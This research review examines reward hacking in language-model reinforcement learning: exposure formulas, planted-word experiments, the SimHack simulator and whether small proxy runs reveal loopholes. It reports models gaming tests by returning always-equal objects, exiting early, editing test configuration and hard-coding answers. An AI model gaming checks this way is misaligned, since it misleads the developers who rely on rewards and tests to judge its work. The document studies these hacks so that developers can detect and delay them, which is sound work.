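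Part of the reason is the advantage formula, which gives an accepted hack an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. But this factor of about 2.6 can't be the whole explanation, because some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread. Dividing 9.4 by 2.6 to adjust for the smaller advantage gives 3.6, which was enough for hacking on hard problems.

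The other part is the hacks that the judge rejects, since GRPO pushes the policy away from those. Let $q$ be the share of all the policy's answers that the judge accepts. Averaged over accepted and rejected attempts, a hack's advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

On hard problems $q$ was around 0.21, and a hack with a 63% false-positive rate gets 1.03. On easy problems $q$ was around 0.64 and the same hack gets −0.02, so training does not reinforce it however often the policy tries it. A hack with a 90% false-positive rate would still gain on easy problems, but only 0.54, compared with 1.69 on hard ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, the AUC on the core judges rose from 0.974 to 0.993. They treat the resulting score as a secondary analysis, but it needs only one more measurement than exposure and explains most of the cases that exposure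 gets wrong.

Harder tasks may also raise a policy's propensity to hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. Most models hacked more often as the games got harder. The experiment did not train the models further, so the result bears on how often a policy would try a hack, not on whether training would reinforce it.

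A proxy run meant to find loopholes should therefore include plenty of problems that the policy rarely solves. The hard and easy problem sets came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference between them. The gap in acceptance persisted within a single source, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on single-source sets.

### What a short run cannot show

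The three control runs without planted patterns stayed free of hacking because their exposure was low. The original policy wrote the 14 patterns so rarely that, even if the judge had accepted all of them, exposure would have been below 0.03, or about eight rewarded hacks in 300 steps.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difficulty in coding. The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

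We can work out how rare a loophole has to be for a short run to miss it. In the main runs, the first patterns to take hold had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded hacks before onset. Suppose that onset takes $R$ rewarded hacks and that they arrive at a steady $x$ per step. Onset then comes at step $R/x$, and a run of $L$ steps shows only loopholes with

$$x > \frac{R}{L}$$

For 300 steps, the limit is between 0.8 and 2.7. For 100 steps, it is between 2.3 and 8.0. A limit in that range would hide several of the loopholes in the table above.

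The rate isn't really steady, because each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely. Up to onset, the first patterns to take hold in the main runs collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting exposure. The two-pattern runs sped up more, to 2.1 to 3.4 times, which is why their onsets came early. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to the 12 first onsets that includes this acceleration:

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\,\log x$$

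Here $t$ is the onset step. The slope is so close to −1 that the fit is effectively $t \approx 280/x$, so the limit for a run of $L$ steps is about $280/L$, or 0.9 for 300 steps.

The lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs was 1.92, twice that figure. The fit leaves out every run in which nothing took hold, so it probably predicts onset too early for weak loopholes. The observed minimum is the better guide in this setup. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, 13 had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92, and hacking took hold in 12 of them. It took hold in none of the other 8. Lyu and colleagues set this threshold using the four core judges, and it correctly predicted the outcome of 8 of the 9 runs with the other three judges.

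By the same arithmetic, a proxy run can miss a hack that the full run would learn. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the full run lasts 5,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each, about 5.1 million in total, and the proxy run lasts 300 steps with 256 rollouts each, or 76,800 in total. If the reward source always accepts the hack and the figure of 280 applies to both runs, the proxy run can reveal a hack that the starting policy writes in at least 0.36% of its answers, while the full run can amplify one that appears in only 0.0055%. A loophole between those two rates would not show up in the proxy run but would still take over the full run. The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice, because one rewarded hack counts for less in a larger batch, but Lyu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, so the effect of changing it is unknown.

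Sampling the starting policy without training it is a way to examine this gap with less compute. A 95% chance of seeing a pattern at least once requires about $3/p$ samples, or 55,000 for the rarest hack in the example. That is only about 1% of the full run's rollouts, but someone still has to notice one strange answer among the 55,000.

### Planted words at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect, a company that sells reinforcement learning runs, concludes in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that no level of rarity makes a hack safe, which sounds like the opposite conclusion.

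Its experiments trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with 128 rollouts each. The reward combined a visible score for the task with a hidden one for using an arbitrary word that the prompt never requested. A program checks for the word, so the false-positive rate is 1 and the exposure is simply 128 times the propensity. In one set of runs, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word:

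| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Exposure | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The exposures are not in the original table but follow from the batch size. Three of the words spread from exposures well below 1.92.

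The rates for the rare words are very uncertain. All six percentages match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.87%, so the first three words might not be in the right order. Prime Intellect also reports no repeat runs.

For words with starting rates above about 1%, Prime Intellect finds that each doubling of the starting rate saves 3 to 5 steps. Exponential growth in the hack rate would produce this pattern, because each doubling would then skip a fixed number of steps. Prime Intellect also says the relationship flattens below 1%, but the table mostly shows larger savings there. Each doubling saves about 15 steps between "ocean" and "midnight", and more than 55 between "Tuesday" and "copper".

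The policy may have been slow to learn to use "Tuesday" because the word was awkward to fit into a forest story, as well as because it was rare. "Copper" fits easily, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it hardly changed the rest of the text. When "Tuesday" was rewarded, the policy learned to write different stories to accommodate it. The share of stories containing "iron", for example, rose by 20 percentage points.

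Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task. In this experiment, the prompts included up to nine constraints, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences, and the rewarded word was "silver".

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
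| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking was slowest when the policy could still make steady progress on the task. Some of these differences are only a few steps and could be chance, but the gap between 38 and 77 probably isn't. In another run, hacking increased under a new rule banning the letter "v", even though the rule should have discouraged use of the hidden word, "silver". Prime Intellect attributes this to the rule making the visible task so hard that the hidden word became the easier way to gain reward.

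Impossible tasks encouraged hacking here, as hard problems did for Lyu and colleagues. Tasks that were too easy also encouraged it, even though easy problems protected the maths policy. The difference comes from how the rewards combine. The maths judge gave an honest solution and a successful hack the same reward, so a policy that could solve the problem had nothing to gain from hacking. At Prime Intellect, the hidden word earned extra reward on top of a perfect visible score. Once every answer passed the visible checks, only the word distinguished one answer from another. Developers should check whether a hack can add to the reward of an honest answer before they count on easy prompts to prevent hacking.

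Prime Intellect also reports that in every run where the policy learned the hack, the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked no more than two steps from takeoff. Takeoff is the point at which half of the answers contain the word. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is always highest when half of the answers earn it, so the peak gives no advance warning.

### Is there a safe level of rarity?

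Taken literally, the two claims don't conflict. The limit $R/L$ falls towards zero as the run gets longer, so no exposure above zero is safe in a long enough run, but every run of fixed length has a floor. "Tuesday" fits both claims, because it was spreading fast but had not reached half of the stories when the run ended.

The most likely reason Prime Intellect's floor was so much lower is its learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the policy. Prime Intellect used 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 that Lyu and colleagues used. Run length does not explain the gap, because Prime Intellect's runs were a third as long, which should have raised its floor.

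The effective difference in learning rate is probably smaller. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) describes a hosted service that trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The word experiments probably used adapters too. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters work best at about 10 times the learning rate of full training, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. If Lyu and colleagues trained all the weights, Prime Intellect's learning rate was still effectively about 7 to 10 times higher.

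If the number of rewarded hacks needed falls in proportion, the 280 becomes 28 to 42, and the floor for a 100-step run becomes roughly 0.3 to 0.4. "Copper" and "ocean" lie at or above that level and "Tuesday" lies just below it, which matches the table more closely than we should expect from such a rough calculation. Prime Intellect measured the time to reach 50% of answers, not the time to rise 5 points, and nobody has tested whether the required number of hacks scales this way.

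The `run_tests()` environment supports the same explanation. Qwen3-4B's exposure there starts at 0.23 at most, far below 1.92, yet a 200-step run was more than long enough for it to learn to hack. Those runs also trained adapters, at a learning rate of 0.00007. When Deng and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.00003, most runs apparently ended before hacks made up half of the rollouts.

The tasks differ too. Prime Intellect's policy wrote about the same forest at every step, so a reward for "copper" in one story applied directly to the next. The maths policy trained on 2,229 different problems, so a hack learned on one had to carry over to the others. The story policy could also add a word without giving anything up, while the maths policy could not answer "{" and still solve the problem honestly.

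A floor measured in one setup therefore doesn't transfer to another. A developer should measure it with the learning rate, batch size and type of task planned for the full run, for instance by planting a harmless pattern at several known rates and seeing at which rates it spreads. Exposure is most reliable for comparing loopholes within a single run, where these settings are the same. Across coding runs with different settings, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach onset.

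## Forecasting the full run from small reference runs

Exposure ranks the loopholes within one run, but developers often have to choose between runs that differ in learning rate, number of rollouts or prompt order. They can already forecast ordinary performance from smaller runs fairly well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) predicted the validation performance of a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours by extending a curve fitted to less training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve, one that keeps rising and one that levels off, to the first 200 steps of two runs. The curves separated only after step 200. When the runs continued to step 350, one stayed closer to the rising curve and the other mostly levelled off. Forecasts held up well on maths benchmarks and less well on coding and planning.

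Hacking is harder to forecast this way because the hack rate can stay near zero until a few chance rollouts make it rise. To address this, Deng and colleagues at Google Research and the University of Illinois built a simulator called SimHack, described in October 2026. They fit it to a few small runs, then simulate the full run many times with different random draws. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Simfluence*, simulating training runs to predict how the choice and order of training examples would affect the loss on a given example.

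### How the simulator works

SimHack contains no language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy's next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. A simulated training step goes as follows:

1. SimHack takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for the step.
2. It draws a label for each rollout from the stored probabilities of its prompt.
3. It turns the labels into rewards and the rewards into advantages, much as GRPO does.
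4. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the table of probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of labels, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones.

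The actual program applies the update to log-odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of a correct or hacked answer, relative to "other", from their starting values. Leaving out a momentum term that smooths the changes, the rule is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ scales with the recipe's learning rate, and $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the batch.

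To calculate $b_t$, SimHack gives every prompt a short list of "sender" numbers and a short list of "receiver" numbers, with separate lists for correct answers and hacks. Multiplying one prompt's sender list by another's receiver list gives a measure of how strongly the first prompt influences the second. With 992 prompts, there are almost a million pairs, so fitting a few numbers per prompt is much easier than fitting every pair separately. SimHack calculates $A_t$ in the same way from a second set of lists. Deng and colleagues choose the numbers that best predict the labels at each step of the reference runs.

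In an invented example, a policy hacks on 1% of its answers to each of two prompts. It never solves the hard prompt honestly, but it honestly solves the moderate one 20% of the time.

| | Hard prompt: hack | Moderate prompt: hack | Moderate prompt: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20% |
| After one hack in 16 rollouts on the hard prompt | 2.5% | 1.6% | 20% |
| After four correct answers in 16 on the moderate prompt | 2.5% | 1.3% | 36% |

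In the first step, the batch contains only the hard prompt, and one of its 16 rollouts is a hack. The hack has an advantage of 3.75, or 0.23 when averaged over the 16 rollouts. Suppose the fitted strength of its influence is 4 on the hard prompt and 2 on the moderate prompt. The log-odds of hacking then rise by 0.94 and 0.47 respectively, so hacking becomes more common on the moderate prompt even though it was not in the batch.

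In the second step, the moderate prompt gets four correct answers and no hacks. If each correct answer influences later correct answers with a strength of 2, the probability of a correct answer rises to 36%, which lowers the probability of a hack.

At a hack rate of 1%, though, the first 16 rollouts contain no hack 85% of the time. If they all fail equally, the first step changes nothing, so two simulated runs can diverge from the start. Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times and record the step at which half of the rollouts are hacks, which gives a distribution of onset steps.

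### Eight recipes for a larger model

For their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B in the `run_tests()` environment. All ten used the same recipe, with a random prompt order, 16 rollouts per prompt and a learning rate of 0.00007. They then forecast how Qwen3-4B would behave under eight recipes. They got the starting probabilities by sampling the 4B model and took the numbers governing how behaviour spreads from the 0.6B runs.

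To check the forecasts, the researchers trained the 4B model ten times on each recipe. They then split the ten runs randomly in half 100 times. For each split, they made a prediction from five runs and scored both it and SimHack's forecast against the other five.

| Recipe for the 4B model | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | 20th-percentile loss, SimHack | 20th-percentile loss, five real runs |
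|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate (0.00003) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Random order 2 (as in the reference runs) | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Most hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Most hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
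| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better. Its predicted median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The zeros in the first row probably come from runs that ended before onset. Hacks normally take 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct answers. At three sevenths of the usual learning rate, they would take roughly 190 to 230, and the runs last about 200. Without the recipe in that row, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. If that recipe came last in every ranking, the correlations over the other seven would be about 0.78 and 0.50.

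SimHack's simulation predicted training better than real runs did because its forecast is fixed, whereas predicting the median of five runs from the median of the other five involves noise in both medians. If we measured the errors in steps, no fixed forecast could average less than half the error of the five-run prediction. The distance between the two medians is at most the sum of their distances from the forecast, and those two distances are equal on average. The limit is only approximate for percentage errors, but half of 23.5% is 11.8%, close to SimHack's 11.3%. SimHack was thus about as accurate as this test could show, and much of its remaining error is probably variation between the real runs.

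The easiest-first recipe shows SimHack's own error more clearly, because the real runs with that recipe agreed closely. For this recipe, SimHack was slightly less accurate than five real runs. On random order 2, where only the model size differed from the reference runs, SimHack's error was 13.8%, above its average. So there is no sign that changing the other settings made forecasting much harder.

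SimHack has little or no advantage at the 20th percentile, which matters more to a developer deciding when to stop. Its average loss was slightly lower only because the forecast from five real runs was so poor on the recipe that puts the most hack-prone prompts last. Across the other seven recipes, SimHack's loss averaged 0.069 and the real runs' averaged 0.055. The loss penalises late forecasts more heavily than early ones, so a value around 0.15 could come from a forecast about 19% too late or about 75% too early. SimHack's loss was near this value on three recipes. Its median errors on those recipes were all below 20%, so the forecasts were probably too late, which is more dangerous than being too early.

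A simpler method would be to train the small model on each target recipe and use the onset of hacking in that run as the forecast. Each run takes about 13 GPU-hours. Deng and colleagues compare SimHack only with runs of the 4B model, so it is unclear how much the simulator adds to an ordinary proxy run. They may already have much of the data for this comparison. Their full dataset contains 325 runs and over 19 million rollouts, and 195 runs trained the 0.6B model in this environment, under 20 settings.

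### Why the starting hack rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hack rate doesn't necessarily lead to earlier onset, which seems to conflict with the pattern in Prime Intellect's planted words. But Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word and kept the policy, task and training settings the same. The initial hack rate also can't explain why onset changes when the same policy is trained with a different learning rate or prompt order.

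SimHack's update rule suggests two explanations. Honest solutions may compete with the hack, as on the moderate prompt in the example, or some hacks may spread to new prompts more easily than others. Deng and colleagues saw signs of the second in another environment, LAZY, where the task is to write the most minimalist code that passes the examples in the prompt. Passing only those examples is enough for full reward. Before training, ordinary wrong algorithms were common among the answers that passed only the examples and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over.

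A developer can use the fitted $\beta$ values to rank prompts by how much a hack on each would increase hacking elsewhere. A grid-colouring problem was at the top of the LAZY ranking. The example rollout returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. The ranking could help decide which prompts to inspect first, but the evidence for it consists of rollouts like this one. Training without the top-ranked prompts would be a stronger test.

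Hacking began earlier in runs with more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues attribute this to larger samples being more likely to include a rare hack. Each step still used 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt increased the batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts. The exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues also predicts earlier onset with more rollouts.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests that the effect is less than proportional. If a group of $n$ rollouts contains one hack and $n-1$ equally bad failures, the hack's advantage is

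$$A_{\text{hack}}=\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

This is 3.75 for 16 rollouts and 7.88 for 64. Dividing by the group size gives the hack a weight of 0.23 in the smaller group and 0.12 in the larger one. Four times as many rollouts produce four times as many rare hacks, each with about half the weight, so the push towards hacking roughly doubles. If onset comes in half as many steps, the policy will have produced twice as many rollouts before onset. Deng and colleagues count onset in steps, so their result doesn't mean that smaller groups allow more training on the same number of rollouts.

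Prompt order also affects when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues suggest that the common practice of starting with easy prompts makes hacking begin earlier, because it concentrates late training on hard prompts, on which honest solutions are rare and compete little with hacks. This would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that hacking took hold only on hard problems.

### Choosing a prompt order with the simulator

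Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a prompt order, or curriculum. They designed a set of orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them and chose four with promising forecasts. They trained the 4B model on these four and on four baselines: a random order, easiest prompts first, most hack-prone prompts first and most hack-prone prompts last.

In real training, the chosen orders delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with the baselines, nearly doubling the number of steps before hacking took over. Accuracy on honest solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 30% to 31.4%.

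This doesn't establish how much of the delay came from the simulator. The researchers designed all the candidate orders to delay hacking, so their own judgement may explain much of it. Training on a few designs that SimHack ranked poorly would help separate the simulator's contribution from theirs. The baseline average also includes the easiest-first order, which reached onset early. Comparing against the random order alone would give a developer who normally shuffles the prompts a better idea of what to expect.

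Across the eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real median onset was 0.79. Much of this correlation could come from the difference between the four chosen orders and the four baselines. If every chosen order had a later onset than every baseline, both in simulation and in real training, then ranking the orders at random within each group would still give an average correlation of 0.76. The test therefore supports using SimHack to separate promising orders from poor ones, but it is much weaker evidence that SimHack can find the best of several promising ones.

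### What the forecast requires

SimHack fits its sender and receiver numbers to particular prompts, so it can't forecast a recipe that adds problems from outside the pool used in the reference runs. Deng and colleagues mention GPTfluence, a successor to *Simfluence* that can handle new examples.

The reference runs and all eight target recipes contained the same loophole. For LAZY, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to five runs of the small model, tested it on five runs of the larger one, and compared the simulated and real hacking curves. These runs all used the same prompt order, and the reported errors and correlations don't include them. Neither the LAZY test nor the test on the eight recipes used reference runs with one loophole to forecast hacking of another.

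The developer must also be able to detect the hack, because fitting SimHack requires a label for every rollout. If the detector misses a hack, that rollout goes into the "other" category, together with failed solutions that earned much less reward. SimHack therefore can't forecast hacking through a loophole that developers haven't noticed. It is most useful when they can detect a known type of hack but can't easily remove the opportunity for it.

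### When simulation saves compute

Each simulation runs on an ordinary processor and takes negligible compute. The ten reference runs took 133 GPU-hours in total, and each run of the 4B model takes 49. If the method needed no other compute, it would save GPU-hours overall after replacing three runs of the 4B model.

But SimHack also needs the 4B model's starting probabilities. If the forecast used all 1,024 answers that Deng and colleagues sampled for each prompt, this step alone took as many rollouts as about 20 training runs.

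Each rollout takes less compute in sampling than in training. Deng and colleagues include it as a one-time cost but don't give a figure, so the following totals depend on an assumption about how much of a training run's compute goes into generating rollouts:

| Share of training compute spent on rollouts | Initial sampling | Sampling plus reference runs | Equivalent number of 4B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
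| One quarter | About 250 GPU-hours | About 385 GPU-hours | 8 |
| One half | About 500 GPU-hours | About 640 GPU-hours | 13 |

These totals leave out any similar sampling of the 0.6B model, whose starting probabilities SimHack also needs for fitting.

SimHack saves compute only when the developer compares several recipes. Training the 4B model five times on a single recipe takes about 245 GPU-hours, which is less than either SimHack total. Doing the same for eight recipes takes about 1,960 GPU-hours, three to five times as much as SimHack. The saving grows with each further recipe that starts from the same policy, but a different starting policy would need its own sampling.

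Taking fewer samples would use less compute but make rare hacks harder to measure. At the 4B model's initial rate of 0.09%, even 1,024 samples per prompt contain fewer than one hacking attempt on average. When a prompt's samples contain no hacks, Deng and colleagues set its hack probability to a small positive value. With fewer samples, more prompts would start from this arbitrary value, which affects how soon the first hacks appear in the simulation.

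## When the result of a small run carries over to full training

Deng and colleagues could carry their forecasts from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion one partly because they knew the loophole and every run contained it. Suppose instead that a developer trains a small policy for 50 steps, finds no hacking and starts the full run. That decision rests on four assumptions:

- The full run has no loophole that the proxy run lacked.
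- The small policy is able to find the hack and carry it out.
- The proxy run lasts long enough for the hack to appear.
- Someone recognises the hack when it does.

A developer who uses proxy runs to rank recipes, or to predict when hacking will start, also assumes that order and timing carry over.

Hacking in a small run carries over to full training under fewer assumptions than the absence of hacking does. If the small policy hacks the reward, then the loophole exists and a policy can find it in the time available, though the full-size policy may not exploit it.

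### Loopholes that only the full run has

A proxy run's reward can be harder to exploit than the full run's, even when both use the same kind of reward, because test suites leave more unchecked on longer tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run visible tests that checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query. The specification already required everything in the hidden tests, so the researchers measured hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

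The largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The gap can also include failures other than cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table, but others built features that worked alone and failed to share data, which can happen without any attempt to cheat.

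Zhao and colleagues had the agents revise their code against the visible tests, without training them. In reinforcement learning, those tests would be the reward. A developer who saves compute by using only short tasks in the proxy run could therefore miss most of what a model could exploit in the full run.

### Hacks beyond the small policy's ability

Some hacks appear only above a certain model size. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, using nine deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys but the reward measured average speed. Smaller policies let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped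 the car before it could merge, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car stuck.

For five of the nine rewards Pan and colleagues tested, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly at a particular size, when the agent switched to a different behaviour. Smaller agents showed little sign of these switches, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends will not catch every case of hacking. However, their agents were small networks for control tasks. A language model has already learned a lot about tests and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so its behaviour may switch at a different size or more gradually.

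Beigi and colleagues found a similar jump in coding models. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with the same flawed tests and the same training budget. The tests had three known exploits: returning an object whose equality check always succeeds, ending the program early, and editing the test framework's configuration file.

| Model size | Evaluator-modelling score after training | Hack rate after training |
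|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

The evaluator-modelling score measures how well a model can work out what the evaluator will accept. The researchers show the model a programming task with a solution that passes the flawed tests and fails the complete ones. They ask three separate questions:

1. Does the solution solve the task?
2. Would a limited test suite accept it?
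3. Is there a concrete way in which it could pass without solving the task?

Two judge models rate each answer from 0 to 5 on how clear and specific it is. The score is the share of these hacked solutions for which all three answers get at least 4. Because the judges don't see any test results, a confident wrong answer to the first question can still get a high rating. The third question limits this problem because the model has to describe a specific exploit.

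Three sizes are too few to show where between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters the jump occurs, or how abrupt it is. The difference between the 7-billion and 14-billion models may also be partly due to instruction tuning. The 7-billion figures match those that Beigi and colleagues report for a base model, while the 14-billion figures match the instruction-tuned model in their main experiment. An instruction-tuned 7-billion model scored 0.74, nearly as high as the 14-billion one.

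The 1.5-billion-parameter model also hacked the reward, at a rate of 8%. That is far below the 25% that Beigi and colleagues require for onset, but it would count as onset under the 5-point rule if the rate started near zero. A developer watching for hacking to take over the run would have approved this reward. Reading a few dozen rollouts would probably have revealed the loophole, though not how badly a larger model would exploit it.

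No single model size is sure to reveal every hack. Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to write a test function that just prints values, which takes much less skill than building an object that compares equal to everything. Harder tasks can also make a hack too difficult for a model. Khalifa and colleagues' trained models all hacked less on LeetCode problems than on an easier set, which the researchers attribute to the hacks being harder to carry out.

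### Ability without inclination

The evaluator-modelling score also rose before hacking did. In the 14-billion model's training, it passed 0.35 at about step 124, while the hack rate reached 25% at about step 164. Some of this 40-step lead comes from the high threshold for hacking, so the lead would shrink under the 5-point rule. The comparison is more convincing among checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of their answers. Twenty steps later, the hack rate was 5% for those that had scored low on evaluator modelling and 37% for those that had scored high.

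Some evidence suggests that the ability behind the score contributes to hacking. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the related directions in the model's activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The model also failed more tasks in the ordinary way, so the suppression did more than reduce hacking.

A model can understand the evaluator and still hack less than others. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest score, 0.82, in the comparison of model families, but it hacked in 48% of its answers, a lower rate than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited its hacking.

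EleutherAI found a bigger gap between models' ability to exploit and their inclination to do so. It fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen fell below 5%. A developer who used a Qwen model as the proxy for a GPT-OSS run could therefore get a clean result from a policy that was just as able to hack. Using a small policy from the same model family is safer, as is checking whether it can hack when told to. If it can't, a clean run is very weak evidence that the reward is hard to hack.

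Whether a small run's result carries over also depends on the starting policy's earlier training. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with the gold check. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the evaluator-modelling score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and hacking passed the 25% threshold in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. If a full run starts from a policy with this kind of history, it could look clean at first, and a proxy run from a fresh small model would predict that hacking starts much later than it does, or not at all.

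### Runs in which hacking never took hold

EleutherAI's Qwen 3 models barely learned to hack, although the group tried single answers, second attempts after feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. In one run, the gap between the flawed checkers' scores and a secure checker's scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of this gap came from honest solutions whose bugs the flawed checkers missed. A short proxy run in this environment would have shown little sign of hacking, despite the exploitable checkers.

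*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post, describes seven failed attempts to train a hacking policy. The experimenter first taught Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play Wordle, a word-guessing game, from 24,000 examples. The experimenter then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding it for coloured tiles, which are green for a correct letter in the right place and yellow for a correct letter in the wrong place. Some of the rewards gave more reward for yellow than for green, which should have encouraged the model to collect clues instead of solving the puzzle.

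In the early attempts, exploiting the reward scored only about 0.03 or 0.04 more than playing well, and the policy got better at Wordle instead. In one run, the share of games it solved rose from 57.5% to 68%. For the sixth attempt, the experimenter added up the tiles over all guesses so that long games earned a higher reward. A policy that dragged out its games could then score about 3.3, compared with about 2 for a fast solver. Hacking still didn't last, and removing the KL penalty in the seventh attempt made no difference.

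The sixth run seemed to hack for a while. Games averaged 5.38 and then 6.00 turns around groups 60 to 80, but only 3.75 turns at group 100. However, each average may come from a single secret word, and a hard word makes games longer whether or not the policy is hacking. The averages match totals of 43, 48 and 30 turns over eight games, and each of the experimenter's training groups consisted of eight games with the same word.

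The model was capable of the hack, although reinforcement learning had not produced it. When the experimenter fine-tuned the model on games by a scripted player that exploited the reward, its tile score rose from 0.390 to 0.527 and its score for solving quickly fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Reinforcement learning had little opportunity to produce the hack because a run contained only 800 games (100 groups of eight), about as many rollouts as three steps of the standard `run_tests()` run.

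Small proxy runs may also stay free of hacking because the model is still getting better at the intended task, which slowed hacking in Prime Intellect's runs. In Pan and colleagues' Atari simulation, the true reward at first rose with the flawed one and fell only after longer training. A proxy run that ends during this early phase stops before hacking becomes the easiest way to gain reward.

### What a clean run rules out

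We can put a number on how much hacking a clean run allows. Suppose that a proxy run has 50 steps of 256 rollouts, 12,800 in total, and none of them is a hack. If every rollout has the same independent chance $p$ of being a hack, the probability of seeing none in $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

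For 12,800 rollouts, the limit is about 0.023%. A full run of 8,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each produces 8.2 million rollouts. At that rate, about 1,900 of them would be hacks even if the policy never changed.

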